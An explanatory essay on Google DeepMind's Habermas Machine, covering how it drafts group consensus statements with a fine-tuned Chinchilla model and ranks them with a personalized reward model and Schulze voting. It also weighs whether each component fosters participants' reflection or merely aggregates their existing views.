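# The Habermas Machine: how it produces consensus statements, and whether its parts improve reflection or only aggregation

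## What the system does and how a session runs

The Habermas Machine is a research system from Google DeepMind for helping a small group of people find common ground on a political question. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question such as whether voting should be compulsory. The system combines the opinions into a group statement, a paragraph meant to win the whole group's endorsement, and revises it after the participants criticize it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024, with experiments on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Their main result was that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals.

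The system runs on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write text. The DeepMind team started with a model named Chinchilla and fine-tuned a large and a small version of it, which means they trained each one further on examples chosen for a particular job. The large version, the generative model, drafts candidate statements from the participants' opinions. The small one, the personalized reward model, predicts from a person's written opinion how highly that person would rank each candidate. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner, simulating an election before anyone in the group has voted.

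Tessler and colleagues named the system after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher of the public sphere, because, as they read him, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions. In April 2025 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported his objections. According to a summary in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. DeepMind answered that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service, but it remains in use in the research literature. Alex Ross of *The New Yorker* wrote that Habermas "was horrified when he heard about the scheme" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, 2026). The political theorist Palomo Hernández,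 in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), also thinks the designers misread Habermas, for whom people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it.

### Mediation in private

Human mediators sometimes hold a caucus, a private and confidential meeting with one party to a dispute. *Caucus* (Moore, 1987) describes these meetings as often useful for breaking a deadlock. Tessler and colleagues borrowed the idea for the Habermas Machine, a "caucus mediator" that deals with each participant separately, then makes a proposal designed to be acceptable to all of them.

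There is some evidence that people behave better when they meet a mediator privately. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* reports on 51 hearings observed at a dispute settlement center in western New York. In caucus, where disputants met the mediator without the other side, they showed less direct hostility than in joint sessions, gave more information and proposed more new alternatives. This applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. The New York disputants also had joint sessions, and they were talking to a person who could ask them what they meant. In a standard Habermas Machine session, participants never meet or read one another's opinions, and the mediator asks no follow-up questions.

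In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by much of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call this a "rather absolute form of mediation." They think it may make people more candid, because participants have no audience to please, the machine will not judge them for their views, and they need not attach their names to those views. They also concede that it may do little for trust or empathy between participants.

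### The session in order

A session lasts about an hour and covers three questions, with roughly 15 minutes for each. Most participants came from a crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers told them that an algorithm had written the group statements.

The questions concerned British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatize the National Health Service. The researchers wrote 175 of them, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 more like them, and kept about 5,500 after checking for clarity, safety and potential to start a varied discussion. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the designers and a model set the agenda, but grants that the choice of questions is not really part of the machine and that a group could use it on its own question.

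Before deliberation begins, each participant rates a position statement for each of the three questions on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." A position statement is a one-sentence claim, such as "Taxes are too high." Participants also rate how important each question is.

The first question then opens, and participants have five minutes to privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Opinions averaged 65 words and typically included a position and a reason or two.

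The system turns these opinions into several initial group statements, usually four, within seconds. Participants rate each statement on endorsement, meaning how far they personally agree with it, and on the quality of its argument, whatever they think of its conclusion. They then rank the statements by how far they agree with each, and the Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule, picks the winner from these rankings. The simulated election inside the system uses the same rule. A winning statement from the full system has therefore won two elections, one against 15 other drafts on predicted rankings and one against the other statements shown to participants on their actual rankings.

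The winner goes back to the group for the critique round, in which each participant writes a short criticism of it, again in private. The system then uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to generate a set of revised statements. Participants rate and rank these as before, and the Schulze method again picks a winner. The design allows further rounds of critique, but the experiments stopped after one.

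Participants finish the question by choosing between the initial and revised winning statements. They then fill in a short survey on whether and how the process affected their views.

Once the group has gone through all three questions, everyone again rates the position statements and the importance of the questions. Participants give these ratings only at the start and end of the hour, so they re-rate the first topic after spending about half an hour on the other two. This makes the second rating a somewhat stricter test than one taken right after the final statement. Because both ratings happen on the same day, they cannot show whether a changed view lasts.

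Palomo Hernández counts only four occasions on which a participant acts on a question, two for writing opinions and two for evaluating the machine's statements. This count omits the final choice and the surveys, but Palomo Hernández is right that participants never address one another.

The researchers varied this protocol in some experiments. When they compared the system with human mediators, each group saw one statement from each source, worked through four questions instead of three, and had no critique round. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, modeled on the bodies of randomly selected residents that some governments convene to consider policy. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes such assemblies, recruited 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions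 in April and May 2023 and deliberated on nine questions, including Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. They followed the standard procedure, without the expert testimony and fact-gathering that normally precede deliberation in a citizens' assembly.

### A session on compulsory voting

One of the transcripts in Tessler and colleagues' supplementary materials shows five people considering whether voting should be compulsory, and in particular whether the government should fine citizens who do not vote.

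The session was part of an experiment comparing versions of the system, so each of the four initial statements came from a different version. One came from the full system, and another came from the fine-tuned generative model without a simulated election to select among its drafts. The other two came from the original model without fine-tuning, one with a simulated election and one without.

The full system's statement won the participants' vote. It acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but came down mainly against it. As a compromise, it proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. Like a mediator's proposal, this kept the aim one side cared about (more people voting) and dropped the means the other side objected to (fines). None of the five participants had written that idea, so a tally of their opinions could not have produced it. It presumably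 came from the model's training, since arguments about turnout are common in political writing.

The critique round had much less effect, and the revised statements all differed from the initial winner only in small details. This time the winning text came from the fine-tuned generative model without a simulated election. Participant 1 had stopped taking part by then, for reasons not given in the transcript.

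At the end, four of the five participants had come to agree that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. Participant 1 still disagreed. The researchers measure group agreement as the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of a group on the two sides of a position statement. A four-to-one split is 80% against 20%, so it scores 60.

This session is only weak evidence that a clever compromise won people over. The statement that introduced the turnout proposal also leaned against compulsory voting, so a single session can't show whether people were responding to the new idea or to seeing where the group was heading. The session also barely tests the critique round, because the one person who held out had apparently left before the system could use their objections.

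### Aggregation and reflection

The four who converged may have reconsidered their views on fines, or the system may have found wording that suited views they more or less held already.

Aggregation combines the views people already hold into one output. Counting votes is the simplest example, and Tessler and colleagues in 2026 use the word in roughly that sense, for the step that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking. A paragraph that blends five opinions is also aggregation, though with more nuance than a tally. Reflection happens when a person reconsiders a view in light of reasons, objections or information. Because it takes place in a person, a document can improve a good deal without it.

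The distinction matters a great deal to theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that collective decisions should rest on reasoning among free and equal citizens and not merely on a count of their preferences. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) traces one version of the idea to Bernard Manin, who argued in 1987 that a decision gets its legitimacy from the process in which people form their will, not from a will they had already settled. If Manin is right, even a perfect aggregator would leave out what makes a decision legitimate. Palomo Hernández criticizes the Habermas Machine on these grounds, arguing that its design treats preferences as formed elsewhere and only tries to maximize the ones people bring. The designers concede part of this. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind a deliberation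 and put aggregating opinions fairly ahead of evaluating their substance.

Participants may still reflect during a session, since people can reconsider a view without talking to anyone. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, examined a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase, much of which they spent thinking for themselves, than in the formal discussion. This is only one jury on one issue, but it is a reason not to assume that people don't reflect when a procedure has no discussion. Someone might notice a gap in their opinion when they put it into 65 words, or when they look for the flaw in a paragraph. Palomo Hernández accepts that the machine might prompt private reflection of this kind, but objects that it would not rest on any public exchange of reasons.

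Since the system has several parts, and they do very different things, a verdict on the whole would hide too much. Three tests can be applied to each part:

1. Does it put new reasons or information before a participant?
2. Does it change the participant's judgment, or only the text?
3. Did anyone measure the gain by something other than endorsement?

Reflection needs new material. The Australian jurors had an information phase, but participants in a Habermas Machine session get no briefing and hear no expert, and the system does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues therefore warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Participants encounter new material only through the group statements, which may paraphrase another participant's argument or occasionally, as with the turnout proposal, introduce an idea that nobody in the group had put forward.

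People may approve of a revised group statement more because their judgments changed or because the text improved. If a revision drops a phrase that irritated someone, that person will probably rate it higher, and may not have reconsidered anything. Ratings of the position statements help distinguish the two, because the wording of those statements stays fixed while the group statement changes. In the main experiments these ratings did shift, and group agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. This does not prove that people reflected, since they can also move toward a group's view without weighing its reasons.

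The designers trained the system to maximize endorsement, so a high endorsement score mostly confirms that the training worked. Tessler and colleagues also point out that participants may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, and not because it matches their own view. Researchers who study deliberation use other measures. The Deliberative Reason Index, which *How Deliberation Happens* applies to 19 deliberative forums, tracks whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, scored the quality of discussion itself. The *Science* paper reports neither kind of measure. Participants and 155 outside judges did rate quality, but only the quality of the statements. The only evidence of how the process affected participants is their position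 ratings and their own accounts in the surveys.

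## How candidate statements are drafted

The generative model writes every word of a group statement. The later steps only choose among its drafts or trigger new ones, so any compromise that nobody in the group had thought of comes from the drafting step.

The model is a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had already developed most of the method with a prototype in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), and several of them went on to build the Habermas Machine.

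### From opinions to drafts

Chinchilla in its original form only continues a piece of text, so the researchers had to write the beginning of a document that a consensus statement would naturally complete. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* gives the prototype's prompt. In it, a citizens' jury has the task of finding consensus opinions on various questions. The question and the participants' opinions follow, and the prompt ends with the words "After a good debate, the citizen's jury came to the following consensus view," leaving the model to write the consensus statement.

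The model writes the kind of text that comes at the end of a deliberation, although the group has not deliberated. Bakker and colleagues thought that reports from real citizens' juries were a good template for consensus statements, and they found that fine-tuning needed less data and worked more reliably with the jury sentence than without it.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The prototype picked only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. Because each pick is random, the same opinions lead to a different statement on each run, and 16 runs give the 16 candidates. When the full system shows participants four initial statements, each is the winner of a separate batch of 16, so the model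 has written 64 drafts for that group.

The prototype also shuffled the opinions before each run, which adds variety and keeps any one person's opinion from always coming first. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of inputs affects language-model summaries, and treats this as a fairness problem. DeepMind's later experiments kept the shuffling. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which reuses data from a 2023 experiment, the researchers generated about 20 random orderings of the opinions for each prompt.

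The prototype had no critique round. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues trained the same generative model to write both initial and revised statements by adding critiques to its training data. When the model writes a revised statement, its prompt contains the opinions, the winning initial statement and the critiques.

The prompt also limited group size. Bakker and colleagues used groups of four or five people partly because Chinchilla could handle only a handful of written opinions at once. This limit has since mostly disappeared. Tessler and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, a newer Google model, could fit a thousand opinions into its prompt.

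### Where the questions came from

To train the model, the researchers needed thousands of questions on which ordinary people disagree. For the prototype, they wrote 152 themselves. A program then repeatedly listed ten of these, chosen at random, in a prompt about a "friendly and safe" computer system that generates debate questions. Each time, Chinchilla wrote an eleventh, and the program kept it if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and was not a duplicate.

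The researchers read all 3,500 questions and kept 2,922. They threw out those that made no sense, used technical jargon, rested on a false assumption, proposed violence, concerned other countries' decisions, or were too narrow or too broad for reasonable disagreement. They also dropped questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, particularly about groups defined by traits such as race, religion, disability or sex. The team later repeated this process on a larger scale for the Habermas Machine.

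The vetting seems to have worked as a safety measure. Participants in the prototype experiments pressed the button for reporting harmful content nine times, each time by mistake. But the model therefore learned from disagreements that someone had already judged safe and reasonable, and many of the disputes that most need a mediator would have failed that vetting.

A model trained on these questions might learn stock answers to familiar topics. To test for this, the researchers grouped the questions by topic and kept some topics out of training. The Habermas Machine's training questions came from a set with 105 clusters, and the team held out 12 topics. In the prototype, participants on average agreed more with the model's statements than with one another's opinions 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% on new ones. The model therefore does not seem to need training on a particular topic.

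### Training the model on its own drafts

The training works as a loop:

1. Participants write opinions, and the current version of the model drafts statements from them.
2. The participants rate the statements for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale.
3. The researchers keep the statements with high average quality ratings.
4. They fine-tune Chinchilla on those statements, each paired with the opinions behind it, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text from similar opinions. Then they start again with new participants.

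The prototype had no fine-tuned model in its first round, so ordinary Chinchilla wrote the drafts, sometimes with three worked examples in its prompt. That round yielded 1,525 statements good enough to train on, and the second added 2,355. Bakker and colleagues stopped after the second round because the data were expensive and that round had improved the model only a little. They also showed participants every statement twice to filter out careless ratings, and excluded about a third of the participants in the training data because their ratings were too inconsistent.

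The Habermas Machine's generative model learned from a larger collection, covering 578 groups with 2,473 participants and 1,630 questions. (The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues gives a lower figure of 2,110 training participants.)

The researchers probably trained the model on statements rated above 5 out of 7, or only "somewhat good quality." The main text of the 2022 paper defines "high quality" as an average of 6, but the appendix says that they trained with the lower cutoff and used 6 only for the statements on which they checked the model's progress. The appendix is probably right, since it describes trying five cutoffs and finding that 5 worked best.

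Nobody wrote example statements for the prototype to imitate. Bakker and colleagues thought examples from expert writers might also work, but earlier research on summarization had found that a model trained this way can end up imitating its examples, including the bad ones, instead of meeting the real goal. Their training loop instead makes the model more consistent at something it could already do some of the time. The loop seems unlikely to teach the model a kind of compromise that never appeared in its drafts.

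Although the system is built to find agreement, Bakker and colleagues filtered the statements by quality and ignored the agreement ratings. They wanted the drafts to keep taking varied stances, so that there would be real alternatives at the selection step. If they had kept only the statements that won the most agreement, the model might have learned to write the same safe sort of statement every time.

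Drafts written for the same group can differ widely. In one example, three of four participants opposed a ban on smoking in the home, though two of those three were worried about children. Four versions of the prototype each wrote a consensus statement. One rejected a ban because the home is a private space, another supported a ban where children are present, a third supported a complete ban, and the fourth opposed a complete ban. The third statement summarized the group poorly. A good selection step can discard a draft like that, but it can only choose among the drafts it is given.

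Quality and agreement were not completely separated. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may use "quality" as a proxy for agreement. After the first round, a reward model also selected which drafts participants would see, based on how much it predicted they would agree. The filter did not use agreement, but it was applied to drafts already selected for predicted agreement.

### Do the drafts follow the group's opinions?

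A model could get high ratings by writing statements that please almost everyone but have little to do with what a particular group wrote. To test for this, Bakker and colleagues generated some statements for groups of five from only three or four of the members' opinions, without telling the participants. All five then rated the statements.

Participants whose opinions the researchers had left out of the prompt agreed with the statement less, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality about the same, with a difference of 0.10 points that could easily be chance (−0.05 to 0.25). Both groups read the same text, so their difference in agreement can't be explained by the statements being merely well written or generally agreeable. The result also eases the worry about the quality filter, since participants could evidently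 agree with a statement less without rating its quality lower.

The half-point effect is modest, though. It is half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree," so people whose opinions were left out of a statement still liked it nearly as much as those whose opinions were included. This may be partly because everyone in the group started on the same side on about half of the questions, and the remaining opinions would often have covered the missing person's view. The test also used the complete prototype, including its selection step, so its results do not show how much of the tailoring happened during drafting.

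A statement can follow the opinions without combining them well, and two examples that the researchers picked at random show how much the results varied. In the first, about lowering speed limits, one participant wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel and causes pollution, while the other two were mostly happy with the current ones. The prototype's statement kept the limits, called for stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed educating people about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. Nobody had suggested education. As with the turnout proposal in the compulsory-voting session, the model kept one side's concern and replaced the remedy that the others disliked.

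The second question is whether the government should subsidize house prices. One of the five participants was firmly against it, and another would support it only if the budget allowed. The prototype's consensus statement was a new opening sentence followed by a nearly word-for-word copy of a third participant's opinion. It kept the first person singular, including a line about not wanting the subsidy to look like "a handout to the idle." This draft was chosen over 15 others in the selection step.

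### How much of the range the drafts cover

The selected statement can be no better than the best candidate. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues wrote that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of candidates, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They think the set should ideally reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while individual drafts try different framings and favor different people's views.

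Independent sampling does not guarantee this. The model writes each draft without access to the others, so all 16 can contain the same compromise. If each draft has a 5% chance of producing a statement a dissenter could accept, the chance that all 16 miss it is 0.95 to the power of 16, or about 44%. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also questions whether 16 independent samples are enough, since the number of possible statements is enormous and often infinite.

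Drawing more candidate statements may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports an experiment with a re-created Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The researchers used a language model's probabilities to measure how poorly each statement fit the group member it suited least, so lower scores are better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, and it fluctuated in between without a clear trend. No people rated these statements, and Gemma had no special training for the task, so the result is only weak evidence about the original system. It is also possible that the larger sets contained better drafts and the selection step failed to pick them.

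Language models may also tend to lose unusual views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when summarizing 1,000 responses to a question. This may be less of a problem for the Habermas Machine, because five opinions are much easier to keep track of.

The best evidence on the range of arguments comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,039 short essays by human contributors to *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by five leading language models. The study counted a main argument as unique if no other essay from the same group, human or model, made substantially the same argument in that debate. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. Even when explicitly asked for diverse essays,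 a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The models mostly missed the rarer arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

The models in those tests were given only the question, whereas the Habermas Machine is also given the participants' opinions. In another experiment, closer to the machine's situation, Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, a short biography and a description of the writer's tone, then examined the supporting reasons it produced. Only 18.4% of a model's reasons were unique across the writers it was standing in for, compared with 41.0% among the human writers. The experiment is still not an exact match for a Habermas Machine session, because participants there usually supply a reason or two of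 their own, while the models in the experiment had to come up with theirs.

Kim and colleagues also found that language models moved from supporting an argument to proposing a solution more than twice as often as people did (29.4% vs. 12.3% of the time). The turnout and education proposals fit this pattern, so they may owe more to a general tendency of language models than to anything specific to those groups. The study tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to score essays with common arguments higher than essays with rare ones. If the participants who rated the Habermas Machine's training statements also preferred common arguments, the quality filter would have narrowed the drafts further with each round.

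Leaving out an unusual argument may not matter much for aggregation. It is often the right decision, because a statement meant to win everyone's endorsement should probably rest on widely shared arguments. The omission matters more for reflection, because other participants are least likely to have considered unusual arguments.

Some other systems are designed to cover a group's range of views. The method in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) identifies subgroups of people with similar views and has a language model write a statement for each, with instructions to take a single clear stance and avoid listing several viewpoints. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts sets of statements that represent a group's diverse perspectives with the Habermas Machine's single consensus statement. The two approaches could perhaps be combined by adding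 statements written for different subgroups to the candidates in the simulated election.

Drafting can present participants with a new idea when the model combines several opinions into a proposal that nobody had made. Drafting directly changes only the text, and any change of mind has to come later, when people read it. Bakker and colleagues measured more than endorsement, but their quality ratings and exclusion test show how good a statement is and whose views it follows, not whether anyone learned something from it. The training also doesn't aim to supply reasons. Participants probably gave higher quality ratings to well-argued statements, so the model may have learned to argue somewhat better, but nothing in the training rewards it for giving reasons that are true or new to the group.

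## How the system predicts what each participant will endorse

The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and participants read only the winners, because the drafts are too much to read in a 15-minute round. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment with human mediators, the system's statements averaged 126 words, so 16 drafts come to about 2,000 words and the full 64 to about 8,000. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes this prediction as inferring a "will matrix" instead of eliciting it directly. The matrix is a table of how much each person favors each statement. With five participants and 16 drafts, the personalized reward model fills in all 80 cells.

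### One model for everyone

The reward model is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, one-fiftieth the size of the generative model. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Tessler and colleagues added a linear layer that multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results, so the model outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word.

The model's input is the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement. When the system is choosing among revised statements, the input also includes that participant's critique. A program runs the model once for each participant and candidate statement, then sorts each participant's 16 scores from highest to lowest to get a predicted ranking.

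All participants share the same model, and its predictions are personalized only by the text each participant wrote on that question. If two people write identical opinions, they get identical predicted rankings, whatever else they disagree about. This makes the system easy to use with newcomers, who need no history or profile, but it also means the model has only a few sentences from which to distinguish one participant's preferences from another's.

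### Learning from rankings

The training data are rankings that earlier participants gave to sets of statements. The model scores one statement at a time, but a statement's rank depends on what else is in the set, so the researchers could not train the model on ranks directly. They split each ranking into pairs instead. A ranking of four statements in the order A, B, C, D gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

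To connect these comparisons to scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is now standard for training reward models. If statements A and B have scores a and b, the probability that the participant prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp is the exponential function. Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, so the probability is 3.32 / 4.81, or 69%.

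During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the participant's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the participant preferred A and 1.17 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty, with larger adjustments when the model assigned a low probability to the actual choice.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. The model therefore learns which statements a person would like more, not whether the person would endorse any of them. A participant who would reject all 16 drafts still gets a complete predicted ranking.

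Sorting the scores into a ranking also discards the size of the gaps between them. A draft can rank one place above a rival whether the participant would almost certainly prefer it or would prefer it only 51% of the time. The voting rule that chooses the winner uses only these rankings.

Tessler and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether a participant rated a statement's quality as high or low, and added its errors on this task to the training penalty. Extra tasks like this can help a small model learn more from limited data. But quality is not the same as agreement, so this task may have taught the model to favor well-written statements over ones that suit the participant.

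### The comparison with Gemini

Tessler and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose language model in 2024, could judge people's preferences better than a small model from 2022. They gave Gemini the question and a participant's opinion, without any fine-tuning, and obtained rankings in two ways. In the first, they calculated the probability Gemini assigned to the wording of each candidate statement, averaged over its tokens. In the second, they showed Gemini all the candidates and asked it to rank them.

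Both methods beat chance but predicted people's rankings significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter model did. The same was true when the researchers combined the individual predictions into a ranking for the whole group. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the small model's training on human preference data for this exact task.

The probability method was probably a poor way to use Gemini. It measures whether a statement resembles what the participant might have written, but a good compromise often contains things that no participant would have written. Asking Gemini for a ranking was a fairer test. Even so, the comparison shows the benefit of fine-tuning, not of using a smaller model, and the researchers expected a fine-tuned larger model to work even better.

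An experiment with models from 2025 had a similar result. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then judged summaries that language models had made of other people's opinions. They rated how well a summary represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 3,600 of these cases and tested it on the other 900. Like the Habermas Machine's reward model, it takes a question, one person's opinion and one text as input. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments, where 1 would be perfect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models, the correlation was about 0.20. The small model took 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the others took more than eight seconds.

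The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the advantage of a small fine-tuned model may have shrunk or disappeared. A stronger model could draw better inferences from a participant's words. But part of the difficulty is that participants write so little, and no model can infer a preference that the participant gave no hint of.

### Where predictions go wrong

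The main *Science* article does not report how often the reward model correctly predicts a participant's choice. Some error is unavoidable because people's ratings are not perfectly consistent, and Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a model will probably never predict preferences perfectly.

Participants have a partial safeguard because they vote on the winning drafts and can reject a bad statement that the model overrated. But they never see a good statement that the model underrated, so they can't notice or correct that mistake.

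#### Short and unclear opinions

Participants may write as few as 10 words. Suppose someone writes, "I don't think the government should force people to vote." This makes the writer's view of fines fairly clear, but not whether they would want public money spent on raising turnout, which was the compromise in the compulsory-voting session. The model still has to score that compromise, and with so little text, its score probably reflects what the training participants tended to like. The less a person writes, then, the more their predicted ranking will probably resemble an average person's.

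*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* reports an experiment that supports the idea that longer opinions help. The researchers took written opinions on abortion from 42 people, each of whom had also rated five statements on the subject. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to calculate how probable each statement was as a paraphrase of the person's opinion, first with the full opinion and then with only the last 75%, 50% or 25% of it. The scores matched the person's ratings better when the model had more of the opinion, but the match was fairly weak even with the full text. A fine-tuned model would probably do better at every length, because this one was only prompted and used the same kind of probability measure that worked badly for Gemini.

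An opinion can also be long enough but unclear. When *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked people whether their view differed from most Americans', those who answered yes tended to express themselves with less confidence or clarity. This may be one reason the study's summaries underrepresented minority opinions, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the scores came from the study's own fine-tuned model rather than the participants, so the summaries may have neglected hesitant opinions, or the model may have had trouble matching those opinions to a text. In the Habermas Machine, both problems could affect the same person. The generative model could neglect their opinion when it drafts the statements, and the reward model could have trouble matching that opinion to the statements when it ranks them.

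Tessler and colleagues also cite evidence that language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They compare an inaccurate reward model to a confusing ballot, which can make an election unjust even if officials count every vote correctly.

#### Length and polish

The reward model learns from people's choices, including any tendency to choose a text for its form. Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings, so a model trained on those rankings has probably learned to give longer drafts somewhat higher scores. The system's statements were about 20 words longer than the human mediators', but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

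The effect also appears outside political statements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings among responses to the same prompt. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher, and lists and headings added about two more. People also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative.

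Some preference for length is reasonable in a group statement, because covering five people's concerns takes more words. But a reward model can't easily distinguish a draft that is longer because it includes another participant's point from one that only elaborates on the majority's point.

#### Unequal accuracy across groups

Prediction errors add noise to the result if they are spread evenly across participants, but if they fall mostly on certain people, those people lose influence. Suppose the model orders 80% of pairs of statements correctly for four participants but only 50% for the fifth. The fifth person's predicted ranking counts as much as anyone else's in the simulated election, but is no better than random.

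Reward models may well have uneven accuracy of this kind. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on American opinion surveys by having them score every possible answer to each question. The study turned these scores into a distribution of opinion and compared it with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of the groups. They best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's preferences did not solve the problem.

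Those reward models score text for people in general, whereas the Habermas Machine's reward model uses each participant's opinion and learned from British participants, so any groups it serves badly could be quite different. Elle's finding is most relevant to participants who write very little, because their predicted rankings depend more on the model's general tendencies.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the Habermas Machine works for a varied population. Its training participants were reasonably representative of the UK, except that they included too few people over 65, and the system performed about as well in the representative citizens' assembly as with participants from the crowdsourcing platform. But a good average could hide poor predictions for a small group, and Tessler and colleagues say that targeted tests are still necessary.

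The experiments collected much of the data needed for such a test, including opinions, demographic details and participants' real rankings. Researchers could compare predicted and real rankings by age, education or length of opinion. But participants in a standard session see only drafts that have already won a simulated election, so researchers can't use their rankings to check whether the model was right to reject the others. The experiments that compared versions of the system help with this, because some of their statements skipped the simulated election. Showing participants a few randomly chosen rejected drafts in future sessions would make the test stronger.

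### Asking people instead of guessing

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions during a session and letting them correct any that are wrong. This would reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and give participants some control over the rankings submitted on their behalf. But checking a full ranking means reading all 16 drafts, which is the work the predictions were supposed to save. A more practical version might show only a few pairs of drafts, perhaps those that could change the winner. It would also be better to ask participants for their own choice before showing them the prediction, since they might otherwise just accept it.

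They also suggest that the system ask a participant a clarifying question when its predictions are uncertain. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough measure of that uncertainty, because a probability near 50% means the model can't predict which of two drafts the participant would prefer. But the probability can be near 50% either because the participant's opinion contains too little information or because the participant is indifferent, and a question would help only in the first case.

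*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a working system of this kind, though not for political opinions. Participants judged whether a character in a simple farming simulation behaved respectfully, or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Each person first explained their reactions to a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features their judgments were based on and suggested others they might consider, and the person replied. Next, the system asked about the example it was least certain about. An example's uncertainty score was 0.9 out of 1 if the system gave the two possible answers probabilities of 55% and 45%, and 0.1 if it gave them 95% and 5%.

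The whole conversation then went into the prompt of a language model, which predicted the person's judgments on 50 further cases. Its predictions were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a version that had the person's explanations but not the reflective dialogue. The two studies had only 30 participants in total, all recruited at one university, and used GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. Still, the result suggests a short conversation can reveal preferences that a person's first explanation leaves out.

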